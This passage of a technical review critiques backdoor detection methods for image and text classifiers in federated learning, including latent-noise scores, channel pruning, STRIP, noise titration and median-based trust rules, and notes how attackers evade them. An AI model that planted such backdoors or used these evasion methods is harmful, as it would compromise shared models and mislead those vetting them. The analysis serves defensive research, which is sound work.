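This partly answers the objection that the sharp boundary may be far from the anchor. If the anchor is a clean example, the target class's boundary is probably closer than it would be without the backdoor. But the numbers compare classes within one network, while the latent-noise score compares networks. The target class can be unusually close compared with other classes in its network and still be too far away for the noise to reach. If the anchor is instead a tensor of Gaussian random numbers, its features may be far from those that Iwahana and colleagues measured for clean examples.

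### Neurons that respond too strongly

A related claim is that backdoors depend on a few unusually sensitive neurons. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some part of the network must amplify it. Pan and Tang quantify this for another of their tests. Suppose the trigger changes the inputs to the last hidden layer by a distance of at most ε, and the target class's logit has to rise by C. If n neurons carry the backdoor and their weights to the target class are at most V, at least one of them must have incoming weights of length C/(nVε) or more, a minimum that doubles when ε is halved.

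This only gives large weights if ε is small. Pan and Tang say ε must be small because the attacker has to get past defences that compare models geometrically. But those defences compare parameters without examining the features of a triggered input, so the attacker can let the trigger cause a large change in those features.

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives some direct evidence that such neurons exist. It studies channels, the groups of neurons in a convolutional layer that detect the same pattern at different positions. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input image that caused it, and an upper bound on it can be calculated from the weights alone. Zheng and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and measured how much the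 trigger changed each channel's output. This change was strongly correlated with the upper bound, and most of the channels with extreme changes had abnormally high bounds.

They then removed every channel whose value was more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

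Iwahana and colleagues got much worse results from the same method. They used the same type of network, dataset and threshold as Zheng and colleagues, and tested five of the same attacks plus one other. Pruning lowered the average attack success rate only to 29.3% and reduced clean accuracy from 93.7% to 75.7%. Against one attack, which warps the image slightly, pruning reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing, and the network still put every triggered image in the target class. On traffic signs, the average attack success rate after pruning was 52%. High Lipschitz constants are therefore a much less reliable sign of a backdoor than the first results suggested, perhaps because they depend on details of training.

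In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to filter models in federated learning with a central server. They prove that a neuron's average response to the trigger is at most the product of its own Lipschitz constant, the Lipschitz constants of the earlier layers and the average size of the trigger. A neuron with a low bound therefore can't respond strongly to a small trigger, but a neuron with a high bound may be unrelated to any trigger.

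A sensitive neuron also doesn't necessarily lower the latent-noise score. If a neuron has incoming weights u, isotropic noise in its inputs typically changes their weighted sum by σ‖u‖, so large weights amplify the noise. But Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found backdoor neurons that were inactive on clean inputs. If the weighted sum is 4 below the neuron's activation threshold and σ‖u‖ is 1, the noise activates the neuron in only 0.003% of draws. Noise added after the activation function avoids this threshold, but it also bypasses the incoming weights, so the score then depends only on the weights from the neuron to the classes. This happens if the image test adds its noise just before the head.

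### Smoothness in clean models

Pan and Tang say that clean models naturally learn smooth boundaries, citing the randomized smoothing work of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. But the guarantee in that work applies to a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, not to the network itself, which had to be trained on noisy images to classify them reliably.

The test only needs clean models to be stable on average under random noise. Even clean networks have adversarial examples, where a tiny change in a particular direction flips the prediction close to real data, but random noise rarely points in one of those directions.

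That reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to backdoored models. Abad and colleagues assume that under most small random changes, a triggered input stays in the target class and a clean input stays in its own class. They reason that a trigger has to survive image compression and resizing to be useful. When the trigger is itself a small change, they say that both conditions could not hold in a space with few dimensions. Both can hold in a space with many dimensions, because almost all random changes point away from the trigger's direction.

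Abad and colleagues make this assumption about changes to the input. If it also holds for changes to the latent features, a backdoored model can be as stable under random noise as a clean one, even when the anchor contains the trigger.

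## Experiments on how backdoored networks respond to noise

Two studies from 2020 measured how backdoored image classifiers respond to noise. One added noise to images with a trigger and found that it rarely changed a backdoored network's prediction. The other added noise to images without a trigger and found that it affected backdoored networks much more than clean ones. This difference in images explains most of the apparent disagreement between the results. Both studies added Gaussian noise to the pixels, so applying their results to noise in latent features requires a further inference.

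### Noise on images that contain the trigger

*Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee et al., 2020) found that a backdoored network's predictions on triggered images are stable under a little noise. One might expect the opposite, because a triggered image still looks mostly like its original class and so could lie in a small pocket of the target class, where a little noise would change the prediction.

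They made 250 copies of an image, added fresh Gaussian noise to the pixels of each copy, and recorded the label the network predicted for each. Their measure, W, is the entropy of those 250 labels. It is 0 if every copy gets the same label, 0.33 if 225 copies get one label and 25 get another, and 2.30 if ten labels are equally common.

In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), W was much lower for images with the trigger than for clean images, especially when the noise was weak. A patch that the network had not seen in training had no such effect. W also fell as the attack success rate rose, with a correlation of −0.77 across 17 backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks. On Fashion-MNIST, Grosse and colleagues trained ten networks to classify images with the trigger as the class after their true one, and the correlation was −0.58 over 79 combinations of network and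 class.

The main test used three clean and nine backdoored networks trained on each dataset. It compared the spread of W in a batch of clean images with the spread in a second batch, which might or might not contain a working trigger. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST.

These numbers measure how well W separates batches with a working trigger from batches without one. They are not detection rates for backdoored models, because a defender vetting a model has no trigger to put in a batch. The CIFAR-10 result may also overstate the contrast, because Grosse and colleagues stopped training early, at about 60% clean accuracy. A network that misclassifies 40% of clean images is probably unstable around many of them. But the Fashion-MNIST networks were about 90% accurate, and the separation there was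 just as good.

Stability doesn't prove that an attacker planted a backdoor, either. Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, on both clean and backdoored networks. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class. Every pattern it found worked on 100% of images and produced the same stability as a real trigger, even in clean networks. Universal adversarial perturbations, which make a network misclassify many images but not necessarily as the same class, didn't produce this stability. The area under the curve was 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, where the perturbed images were less stable than clean ones. The stability seems to come from a pattern that overrides the rest of the image in favour of one class, whether or not the pattern was in the training data.

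Like the vote in randomized smoothing, W does not count changes in confidence that leave the label the same, so W can be low even when the latent-noise score is also low. In a two-class network, if noise lowers the leading class's probability from 0.99 to 0.6 in every copy of an image, W is 0 and the latent-noise score is 0.10 at κ = 5.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier defence, screened single inputs to a deployed model by blending each one with 100 other images and averaging the entropy of the 100 predictions. If the input contains a trigger, the network should confidently predict the target class whatever the other image shows. In one CIFAR-10 network, the highest average entropy among 2,000 triggered images was 0.0000000077, while the lowest among 2,000 clean images was 0.029. With the entropy threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed no triggered images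 on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs, and at most 1.85% on handwritten digits. Predictions for triggered images hardly changed under blending, even in confidence, though blending is a different disturbance from Gaussian noise.

An attacker can remove this stability during training. Gao and colleagues blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels, and added them to the training data. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, but triggered images now had about the same entropy as clean images. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which is another sign of tampering. STRIP also has trouble with triggers that work only on images from certain classes.

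### Later tests with Gaussian pixel noise

In *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*, Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022) returned to Gaussian noise and found that the result depends heavily on how the defender applies it. Their method classifies noisy copies of an input and subtracts the share of the second most common label from the share of the most common one. A large difference suggests a trigger, and the difference is 1 if all the copies get the same label.

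On networks they trained from scratch, their method missed at most 0.15% of triggered images while rejecting 1% of clean ones. They added noise only to the blue channel, inside a square of random size and position, with a strength that depended on the image's brightness, so many of the noisy copies left the trigger almost intact. When they added plain noise to all three channels of the whole image, the method missed every triggered image in 20 of 21 combinations of dataset, trigger and network.

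Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the noise changing the trigger's appearance. The threshold may also contribute. With noise of a fixed strength, an image gets the highest possible value when all its copies receive the same label. If more than 1% of clean images also reach that value, the threshold rises to the maximum and no triggered image can exceed it. So a miss rate of 100% can mean that the noise destroyed the trigger, or just that some clean images were equally stable.

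This is compatible with the near-perfect separation in *Backdoor Smoothing*, which came from batches of images, because triggered images can be more stable than clean images overall even though some clean images are perfectly stable. An audit with one anchor input lacks the advantage of a batch.

Liu and colleagues also retested STRIP. On traffic-sign networks they had trained themselves, it missed every triggered image for all four triggers, although it had missed none in the original traffic-sign experiment. On handwritten digits, its miss rate varied between 0.1% and 20% when they changed only the learning rate, batch size or length of training. Both methods therefore depend on details unrelated to the backdoor.

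Their own method also did poorly on faint triggers. When the trigger was a cartoon spread over the whole image at 90% transparency, the method missed 91% of triggered images on one network and 96% on another. The attack success rates were only 69% and 67%, which fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that a poorly learned trigger gives less stability.

### Noise on images without the trigger

*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020), which seems to contradict *Backdoor Smoothing*, started from images without a trigger and used much stronger noise. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney took their method from the study of physical systems, where researchers gradually raise the noise level and watch how the system responds. They call the method titration, after the procedure in chemistry.

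Erichson and colleagues began with clean images from classes other than the target class and tracked the average logits as the pixel noise increased. The averages hardly moved in a clean network, but in a backdoored network they moved towards the target class, which the researchers describe as a "sink" for noisy images.

To turn this into a test, they measured the share of noisy images for which the network gave any class, no matter which, a probability above 0.95. They plotted this share, called the titration score, against σ for noisy photographs and for images of pure noise. The curves were nearly identical, so they used pure noise for their main results. All the backdoors in the table below use a patch of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger.

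| Dataset and network | Pixel noise σ | Confident predictions, clean network | Confident predictions, backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), LeNet | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes), WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6% to 99.9% |

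Every backdoored network scored well above the clean network in its row. When the trigger was a watermark instead of a patch, all 15 backdoored networks scored 100%. Each test took under two seconds. Erichson and colleagues also varied the intensity of the patch, and the titration score rose sharply at about the intensity at which the trigger began to work. A network that had failed to learn the trigger did not score high.

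The weakest result was 43.6%, for one of the three backdoored PyramidNets. The other two both scored 99.9%, although they differed from it only in the target class. The strength of the sink can therefore depend on which class the attacker picks.

A larger problem is the choice of σ, which ranges from 4 to 100 in the table. Erichson and colleagues chose each value after seeing the curves for clean and backdoored networks, at a point where the curves were far apart. A defender with one unfamiliar network doesn't have both curves. The results show that a good noise level existed for each architecture, but not that a defender could have found it. Each row also has only one clean network, so the table gives little evidence of how much clean networks differ from each other.

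Early in training, a clean network can respond to noise like a backdoored one. Erichson and colleagues plotted curves for a clean ResNet at several stages of training, and in the early stages its share of confident predictions also grew with the noise. This resemblance matters for federated learning, where nodes exchange models from the first round onwards and some nodes have less data than others.

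### Evidence from newer attacks

Both 2020 studies used simple, visible triggers, and attackers now have subtler ones. The later evidence comes from related methods and does not directly replicate either result.

*Model X-ray* (2024) measures the entropy of the class labels across a model's decision regions. On four datasets, models backdoored by seven different attacks had significantly lower average entropy than clean models. One would expect this if the target class took up an unusually large share of the input space, as a sink would. The method was less accurate when the attacker used several target classes.

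Other results suggest that tests with random inputs generalize poorly to new attacks. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models, with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. Existing detectors that need no data, several of which use random noise as input, found fewer than 64.08% of the backdoored models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the detectors looking for the marks of particular triggers and having been evaluated on only a few fixed combinations of dataset, model and attack. The 2020 titration results are similarly narrow, covering two kinds of trigger and five combinations of dataset and network.

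### Expected scores for different anchors

The two 2020 results are consistent with each other if the target class occupies a large region that is hard to leave. An image with the trigger is inside the region and stays there when noise is added. A clean image starts outside, and enough noise can move it in. An image of pure noise may start inside.

The latent-noise score depends on how far the prediction moves from its starting point, so the expected score differs for each kind of anchor. The last column of the table assumes that noise in the latent features has the same effect as noise in the pixels.

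| Anchor input | Effect of pixel noise in a backdoored network | Evidence | Expected latent-noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Can pull the prediction into the target class | Erichson and colleagues | Lower than in a clean network |
| Image with the trigger | Usually leaves the prediction in the target class | Grosse and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | Higher than for a clean image |
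| Pure noise | May change little, because the prediction may already be the target class | Erichson and colleagues | Possibly higher than in a clean network |

The first row agrees with Pan and Tang, who expect backdoored models to have low scores, but that row applies only if the noise is strong enough. Erichson and colleagues show that for small σ the average change in every logit is close to zero, so the shift towards the target class appears only when the noise is too large for a linear approximation.

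The last row matters most in practice because one of the suggested anchors for the image test is a tensor of Gaussian random numbers. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the backdoored ResNets were over 95% confident on nearly all images of pure noise, while the clean ResNet was that confident on 18.9%. The latent-noise score rises with confidence on the anchor, so a backdoored model can score higher than a clean one with a similar head. A rule that flags only low scores will then miss the backdoored model.

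Pan and Tang's own test with random inputs, which builds on STRIP, assumes that an ordinary backdoored model is confident on such inputs. If so, the model should also be confident on a random anchor, which again suggests that its latent-noise score there should tend to be high, unless the attacker has trained it not to be confident.

The score could still be low for two reasons. The backdoor may have lengthened the weight rows in the head, which can give even a confident model a low score, or the tensor may be too weak to reach the sink. If the tensor's entries have a standard deviation of 1, a common choice, it has a tenth of the strength of the noise images in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Predicting the direction of the effect requires knowing both, so a defender who uses this anchor would have to determine the direction by testing models known to be clean or backdoored.

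An ordinary clean image is a better anchor in this respect, because the expected direction is at least the one Pan and Tang assume. The defender then needs an example of the task, which a node in a federated network can take from its own training data.

### From pixel noise to latent noise

Noise in the pixels passes through the feature extractor before it reaches the latent features. Weak pixel noise η changes the features by approximately Aη, where A is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. If η has covariance σ²I, the feature noise has covariance σ²AAᵀ, so it is strongest in the directions to which the extractor is most sensitive. If training on the trigger has made the extractor sensitive to a particular pattern, pixel noise can reveal this. Isotropic noise added directly to the features has the same strength in every direction and does not pass through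 the extractor.

Noise added just before a linear head cannot produce a sink like the one in the titration experiments. Suppose the logit of the anchor's leading class exceeds the target class's logit by some gap. Isotropic noise changes the difference between the two logits by a normal variable with mean zero. This change is large enough to close the gap in less than half of draws, so the target class is predicted less than half the time at any noise level. In the titration experiments, however, heavy pixel noise almost always produced confident predictions in most of the backdoored networks. The latent-noise score can still fall in the image test, but only because the noise scatters the predictions or weakens them.

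The limit assumes that the noise averages zero. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, the random vectors for the head have coordinates between 0 and 1, so they are positive on average. A target class with larger weights than the others can then be predicted nearly every time, and some of the random vectors strongly activate the backdoor.

One experiment added noise to the head's weights instead of its input. Liu and colleagues compared their method with an older defence that repeatedly adds Gaussian noise to the weights of fully connected layers and counts how often an input's label changes. This defence assumes that the labels of triggered inputs change more often than those of clean inputs, the reverse of what STRIP assumes. The networks Liu and colleagues built have only one fully connected layer, so all the noise went into the head.

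On their traffic-sign networks, the defence missed between 8% and 29% of triggered images, depending on the trigger. Most triggered images were therefore less stable than nearly all clean images. On their CIFAR-10 networks, with the same four triggers, it missed between 85% and 100%, even after they had tried to tune the noise. So noise in the head can destabilise triggered images that are stable under suitable pixel noise, but the effect varies between datasets. It also varies between inputs for a reason unrelated to backdoors. Noise of standard deviation s in each weight adds noise of standard deviation s‖z‖ to each logit, so inputs with longer feature vectors get more logit noise. Latent noise doesn't depend on ‖z‖ in this way, so the two tests could rank the same inputs differently.

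The text test is closer to the pixel experiments. A sink could form in the layers after the noise, and the trigger lies in the same space as the noise. Pan and Tang's attacker adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by 0.02, to one token's embedding, while the audit adds noise with σ = 0.12 to every token's embedding.

If the coordinates of the pattern have a typical size of 1 before scaling, the trigger has a length of about 0.55. The noise on that token is six times as long, at 3.3, but it is spread over 768 directions, so its component along the trigger has a standard deviation of only 0.12. That component reaches the trigger's full length in about one draw in half a million. In the CIFAR-10 titration experiment, a colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels with intensity 1 has a length of 5.2, and at σ = 10 the component of the noise along it is at least that large in 30% of draws. Heavy pixel noise is therefore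 far more likely than the noise in the text test to contain something like the trigger. If the text test does give a backdoored model a low score, it is probably because training on the trigger also changed the network's response to other directions.

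## Comparing a model with its peers

A latent-noise score of 0.55 means little by itself, because a clean model whose prediction for the anchor is uncertain can score just as low. Pan and Tang therefore set no fixed threshold. A node compares each neighbour's score with those of its other neighbours in the same round, and lowers its trust in a model whose score differs from most of the others.

### Distance from the median

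For each neighbour, the node computes

Z = |score − median| / MAD,

where the median is over all the neighbours it audits. To get the MAD, or median absolute deviation, the node takes each score's distance from the median and finds the median of those distances.

Suppose five neighbours score 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.55. The median is 0.88 and the distances from it are 0.02, 0, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.33, so the MAD is 0.02. The values of Z are 1, 0, 1.5, 1 and 16.5, so the last neighbour clearly stands out.

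The more familiar method of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation works badly here. The score of 0.55 lowers the mean to 0.82 and raises the standard deviation to 0.15, which puts that neighbour only 1.77 standard deviations from the mean. With five values, no outlier can be more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean. Pan and Tang chose the MAD to avoid this masking. As long as fewer than half the neighbours are malicious, the median lies within the range of the honest scores, and the MAD cannot exceed the width of that range.

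The rule is two-sided because Z ignores the sign of the difference. If four neighbours score 0.60, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.56, a fifth with 0.99 is 19.5 MADs from the median, even though noise hardly changes its predictions. The method therefore depends less on the argument that backdoors make predictions fragile. A backdoored network that is very confident on a random anchor may score higher than its clean peers, and the comparison can still detect it. The drawback is that a clean model also loses trust if it is unusually stable.

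The constant κ also affects these distances. The five scores in the first example assume κ = 5. With the same average divergences, the outlier would be about 20 MADs out if κ were 1, but only 4 if κ were 50.

### The entropy probe and activation kurtosis

Pan and Tang calculate Z for two other metrics. The entropy probe runs the model on synthetic inputs unlike any real data, such as a checkerboard of extreme pixel values or one word repeated throughout a sequence. For each input, the node multiplies the highest class probability by one minus the normalized entropy (the entropy divided by its maximum). This product is 0 for an evenly divided prediction and 1 for a completely certain one, and the node keeps the largest product across all the inputs.

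Activation kurtosis measures how far a few latent features stand out from the rest on a batch of 16 real inputs. For each input, the node averages the fourth powers of the features' deviations from their mean and divides by the square of their variance. It then averages the results over the batch.

The kurtosis is about 3 if the features follow a normal distribution, 98 if only one of 100 features is active, and 1 if half the features are active and equally strong. So a backdoor that relies on a single dominant neuron would raise the kurtosis, while one spread over many neurons might lower it. Pan and Tang's derivation shows that a strong backdoor neuron raises the average fourth power of the activations, but it also raises the variance in the denominator, so the derivation does not establish whether the kurtosis rises or falls.

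The entropy probe and the latent-noise score partly measure the same thing. Both depend on the model's confidence, and in the image test the suggested anchor is random noise, much like one of the probe's inputs. A clean model that is more confident on noise than its peers may therefore deviate from them on both metrics for that reason alone.

### From deviations to trust

The node adds the three values of Z for each neighbour and converts the sum into a reward:

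r = exp(−(Z_latent + Z_entropy + Z_kurtosis)).

A neighbour exactly at the median on all three metrics gets a reward of 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the deviations grow. The node then updates its running trust in that neighbour, which starts at 0.5:

new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × r.

It excludes any neighbour whose trust is 0.4 or less. It then draws 80% of the rest, favouring those with higher trust, and averages their models. The weight α determines how quickly old audits lose influence. Pan and Tang's paper gives no value for α, so the following examples assume α = 0.1.

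The table continues the example with five neighbours. It assumes that the scores stay the same from round to round and that every neighbour is exactly at the median on the other two metrics, which is the most favourable case.

| Latent-noise score | Z | Reward | Audit at which trust falls below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.37 | 14th |
| 0.86 | 1 | 0.37 | 14th |
| 0.91 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 5th |
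| 0.55 | 16.5 | Almost 0 | 3rd |

The node excludes the outlier quickly, but after enough audits it also excludes three of the four neighbours whose scores are close together. If a neighbour's reward is constant, its trust moves towards that reward. Its trust can therefore stay above 0.4 indefinitely only if the reward is above 0.4, which requires its three deviations to add up to less than 0.92 MADs.

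Few honest models can meet this condition. By the definition of the MAD, at least half the neighbours are one MAD or more from the median. This would be true even if they all sent identical models and the scores differed only because of the random noise draws. A model that is one MAD from the median on all three metrics gets a reward of exp(−3), or about 0.05. At α = 0.1, its trust falls from 0.5 to 0.455, 0.414 and then 0.378, so the node excludes it on the third audit, just as it would a blatantly backdoored model with a reward of zero.

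A different α would not separate honest neighbours much better from those whose reward is always zero. Suppose a node has many honest neighbours, and their values on each metric follow a normal distribution. An honest neighbour's average reward is then 0.07 if the three metrics are independent, and only 0.17 if they are perfectly correlated. At α = 0.02 and an average reward of 0.07, an honest neighbour's trust drops below 0.4 on the 14th audit, compared with the 12th for a neighbour whose reward is always zero.

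Much of this severity comes from the formula's scale. Statisticians usually multiply the ratio by 0.6745, which makes it comparable to a number of standard deviations for normal data, and a common rule flags only values above 3.5, which is equivalent to 5.2 MADs. At that point Pan and Tang's reward has fallen to 0.006, so nearly all of its range covers differences that the common rule would ignore.

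The formula is also undefined when a defending node accepts no neighbours, because the node's new model is the average of the accepted neighbours' models and excludes its own. This could happen in the first round with a threshold of 0.5, which Pan and Tang also tried. Trust starts at 0.5, so a neighbour would pass its first audit only if its reward were above 0.5, regardless of α, which requires it to be less than one MAD from the median on every metric. Among five neighbours with distinct scores, at most two can be that close on any one metric. If the metrics are independent, at least 68% of first audits would leave the node with no models to average.

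Yet accuracy hardly changed when Pan and Tang raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5. Either their metrics are closely correlated or their program handles an empty list in a way the formula does not show, for example by keeping the node's own model. Which explanation is correct affects how to interpret their results, because a node that ignores nearly all its neighbours is also well protected from backdoors.

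Excluding a malicious neighbour slowly can also do harm. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) trained a shared image classifier on 16 nodes with three neighbours each, one of them malicious. When the honest nodes rejected 75% of the attacker's models, the average attack success rate still reached 34%. In another run, the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, and the attack success rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80. At α = 0.1, a new malicious neighbour passes its first two audits whatever its scores are, so its backdoor could persist long after the node has excluded that neighbour.

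### Honest majorities in small neighbourhoods

The comparison with the median works only if most of the audited neighbours are honest. Suppose two honest neighbours score 0.90 and 0.88, and three malicious ones score 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55. The median is 0.57 and the MAD is 0.02. The honest neighbours are 16.5 and 15.5 MADs from the median, while the malicious ones are all within 1 MAD of it, so the node would trust the attackers.

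In their trials, Pan and Tang place the malicious clients so that they are always a minority of each defending node's neighbours. Random placement would not guarantee this. If 6 of 20 clients are malicious and placed at random, an honest node with five neighbours has a 15% chance of having at least three malicious ones. With four such defenders, at least one would have a malicious majority in roughly half of random placements.

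An honest majority of nodes does not ensure that most models are clean, because honest nodes can pass on a backdoor. Biswas and colleagues attacked a network in which only one node in 16 was malicious. Without a defence, the attack success rate among the attacker's direct neighbours exceeded 80%. If several neighbours have the same backdoor, their scores shift together and shift the median.

In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) give this contamination as one of two reasons why defences that work with a central server often fail without one. The other is that each node sees too few models to identify unusual ones reliably.

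With three neighbours, the middle score has Z = 0, the closer of the other two has exactly 1, and the farther has the ratio of their distances from the middle, which can be very large by chance. If the scores of three honest models come from the same uniform distribution, there is an 11% chance that one will be at least 16.5 MADs out, as far as the apparent attacker in the first example. More noise draws do not help if the honest models really differ.

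A MAD rule can work well when there are more neighbours. Bouchiha and colleagues built one that uses distances between parameters instead of noise responses. A node accepts a neighbour's model only if its distance is no more than the median distance plus one MAD, with further limits that tighten over time. The rule is one-sided, so a node never rejects a model for being too close.

The test of this rule used 20 clients, each with ten neighbours, and 15% of the clients were malicious. On traffic signs, with data spread unevenly across clients, the rule limited the attack success rate on the worst-affected honest client to 9.5% and 7.4% for two of the attacks and 37% for a third, IBA, which optimizes its trigger to get past such filters. On CIFAR-10 photographs, IBA succeeded at least 90% of the time against the same rule. Even a robust comparison can't separate malicious models from honest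 ones if their scores on the chosen metric are similar.

### Several opinions on one model

Peers can also help by examining the same model. Biswas and colleagues propose a defence called ARGUS, in which a node uses its own data to try to reconstruct a trigger from each model it receives. If it finds a pattern that works, it requests the patterns that the sender's other neighbours found in that model, and rejects the model only if enough of them found a similar one.

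The method relies on a difference between real and spurious triggers. Nodes that examine a backdoored model tend to recover the same pattern, because they are all finding the trigger the attacker planted. If the model has no backdoor, the patterns depend on each node's own data and look like unrelated random masks.

On CIFAR-10, nodes that acted only on their own findings rejected 43.5% of all updates when data was evenly distributed and 82% when it was very uneven. Only two of the network's 16 nodes were attackers, so most of the rejected updates must have come from honest nodes. When nodes also asked their other neighbours, the rejection rate with very uneven data fell from 82% to 14%, about the same as for a hypothetical defence that knew who the attackers were. With moderately uneven data, ARGUS lowered the attack success rate from 72.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy was 1.4 percentage points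 below the hypothetical defence's.

ARGUS also requires each node to have at least one more honest neighbour than the number of confirmations needed to reject an update. In networks with three neighbours per node, Biswas and colleagues required one confirmation, so every node needed two honest neighbours. In a harder test, where four of eight fully connected nodes were malicious and a rejection required three confirmations, ARGUS caught only 16.4% of malicious updates.

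ARGUS excludes neighbours more cautiously than Pan and Tang's trust rule. Under ARGUS, a neighbour does not lose trust just for being one MAD from the median. A node marks a neighbour as suspect after two confirmed rejections in a row, and ejects it permanently only if another rejection follows within three rounds. Otherwise, the neighbour becomes trusted again.

The same idea would help less with the latent-noise score, which is a single number with no pattern to compare. If a clean model is less confident than its peers on most inputs, comparisons with all its neighbours will give the same low score, and their agreement will wrongly suggest a backdoor.

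### The trials on medical abstracts and traffic signs

Pan and Tang tested the whole defence in simulated networks of 20 clients over 15 rounds and averaged three runs for each result. The text task used DistilBERT and medical abstracts from PubMed, with only 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The image task used the small convolutional network and the traffic signs in GTSRB.

Only four nodes, 20% of the clients, audited their neighbours. Pan and Tang placed these defenders where they could cover as much of the network as possible. Pan and Tang used scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many connections, and random-regular networks, in which every node has the same number of connections.

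They compared their method with FedAvg, which averages the models, and with several defences that ran on all the honest clients. Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. FLAME filters out updates that point in unusual directions, limits the size of the rest and adds noise to the averaged parameters. The table gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy on clean inputs when 30% of clients are malicious.

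| Task and network | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | FLAME | Pan and Tang's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, scale-free | 59.43% / 71.05% | 46.05% / 71.52% | 12.07% / 62.12% | 9.90% / 70.72% |
| PubMed, random-regular | 75.40% / 70.28% | 40.32% / 72.23% | 7.08% / 62.34% | 19.29% / 68.76% |
| GTSRB, scale-free | 59.93% / 78.67% | 26.90% / 78.30% | 9.88% / 73.71% | 4.12% / 85.03% |
| GTSRB, random-regular | 72.55% / 79.38% | 22.06% / 78.77% | 13.68% / 72.81% | 5.01% / 85.70% |

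In the traffic-sign experiments, Pan and Tang's defence had the lowest attack success rate and the highest accuracy of the four methods on both networks, with only a fifth of the clients auditing.

The text results are more mixed. On the random-regular network, FLAME allowed 7.08% of attacks to succeed, compared with 19.29% for Pan and Tang's defence, but its accuracy was 6.4 percentage points lower. With only 10% of clients malicious, trimmed mean did better on both measures, with an attack success rate of 4.24% versus 8.42% and an accuracy of 72.42% versus 68.97%.

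Three runs are few for results that vary this much. The 5.01% on traffic signs, for example, has a standard deviation of 5.66 percentage points. On the scale-free text network, the main results give an attack success rate of 9.90%, but Pan and Tang's separate analysis of audit settings lists 14.03% for what appears to be the same configuration. If the 14.03% figure is used instead, FLAME has the lower rate on that network as well.

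To test how they placed the defenders, Pan and Tang also tried choosing them at random. When 30% of clients were malicious, this raised the attack success rate in all four cases, for example from 4.12% to 12.72% on the scale-free traffic-sign network. But on the random-regular traffic-sign network, random placement did slightly better when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious. Both versions use the same three metrics, so this comparison shows the effect of placement but not of the metrics.

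The way non-auditing clients average models may explain much of the success. Each gives 50% of the weight to its own model, 45% to its defending neighbours and 5% to the rest. An attacker who is not a defender therefore has little direct influence on these clients, even if the defenders' audits are useless. FedAvg gives them no such protection. A fair control would keep these weights and have the defenders reject neighbours at random, at the same rate as the real audits.

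The defenders may have accepted few models. On the random-regular traffic-sign network, averaging 90% of the accepted models gave the same results to two decimal places as averaging 80%. The method rounds up to whole models, so the two percentages select the same number only if a node has accepted four or fewer. A strict trust rule could explain this, but so could the defenders having few neighbours.

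Pan and Tang tested neither their method without the latent-noise score nor the score alone, so the entropy probe, the kurtosis metric or the averaging weights could have produced most of the benefit. They also give no error rates for the score, such as how often it was far from the median for an honest neighbour or close to the median for a malicious one. Biswas and colleagues report such rates for ARGUS, which rejected 82.8% of malicious updates and 2.4% of honest ones in one CIFAR-10 setting. On handwritten characters it rejected 27% to 40% of honest updates, depending on the trigger, yet accuracy stayed close to that of the hypothetical perfect defence. A defence can therefore achieve a low attack success rate and good accuracy while raising many false alarms, and readers cannot tell from Pan and Tang's table how many their method raised.

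Trimmed mean and FLAME are also at a disadvantage because the attackers tried to evade only defences that compare parameters. None tried to evade the entropy probe, so the trials do not test whether the latent-noise score catches backdoors that the probe misses.

Results against other attacks could be quite different. In the traffic-sign tests by Bouchiha and colleagues with uneven data, FLAME limited one attack's success rate to 6.4%, but IBA succeeded 67.9% of the time, with half the share of malicious clients that Pan and Tang used. Results also depended on the shape of the network. On a task with smartphone sensor data, trimmed mean suppressed a backdoor immediately in several types of network, but in one with a few long-range shortcuts the attack success rate was still 43.9% at the end of training. Only two of the 13 defences compared, one of them the MAD rule on parameter distances,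 suppressed that backdoor in all six networks.

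## Calibrating against clean reference models

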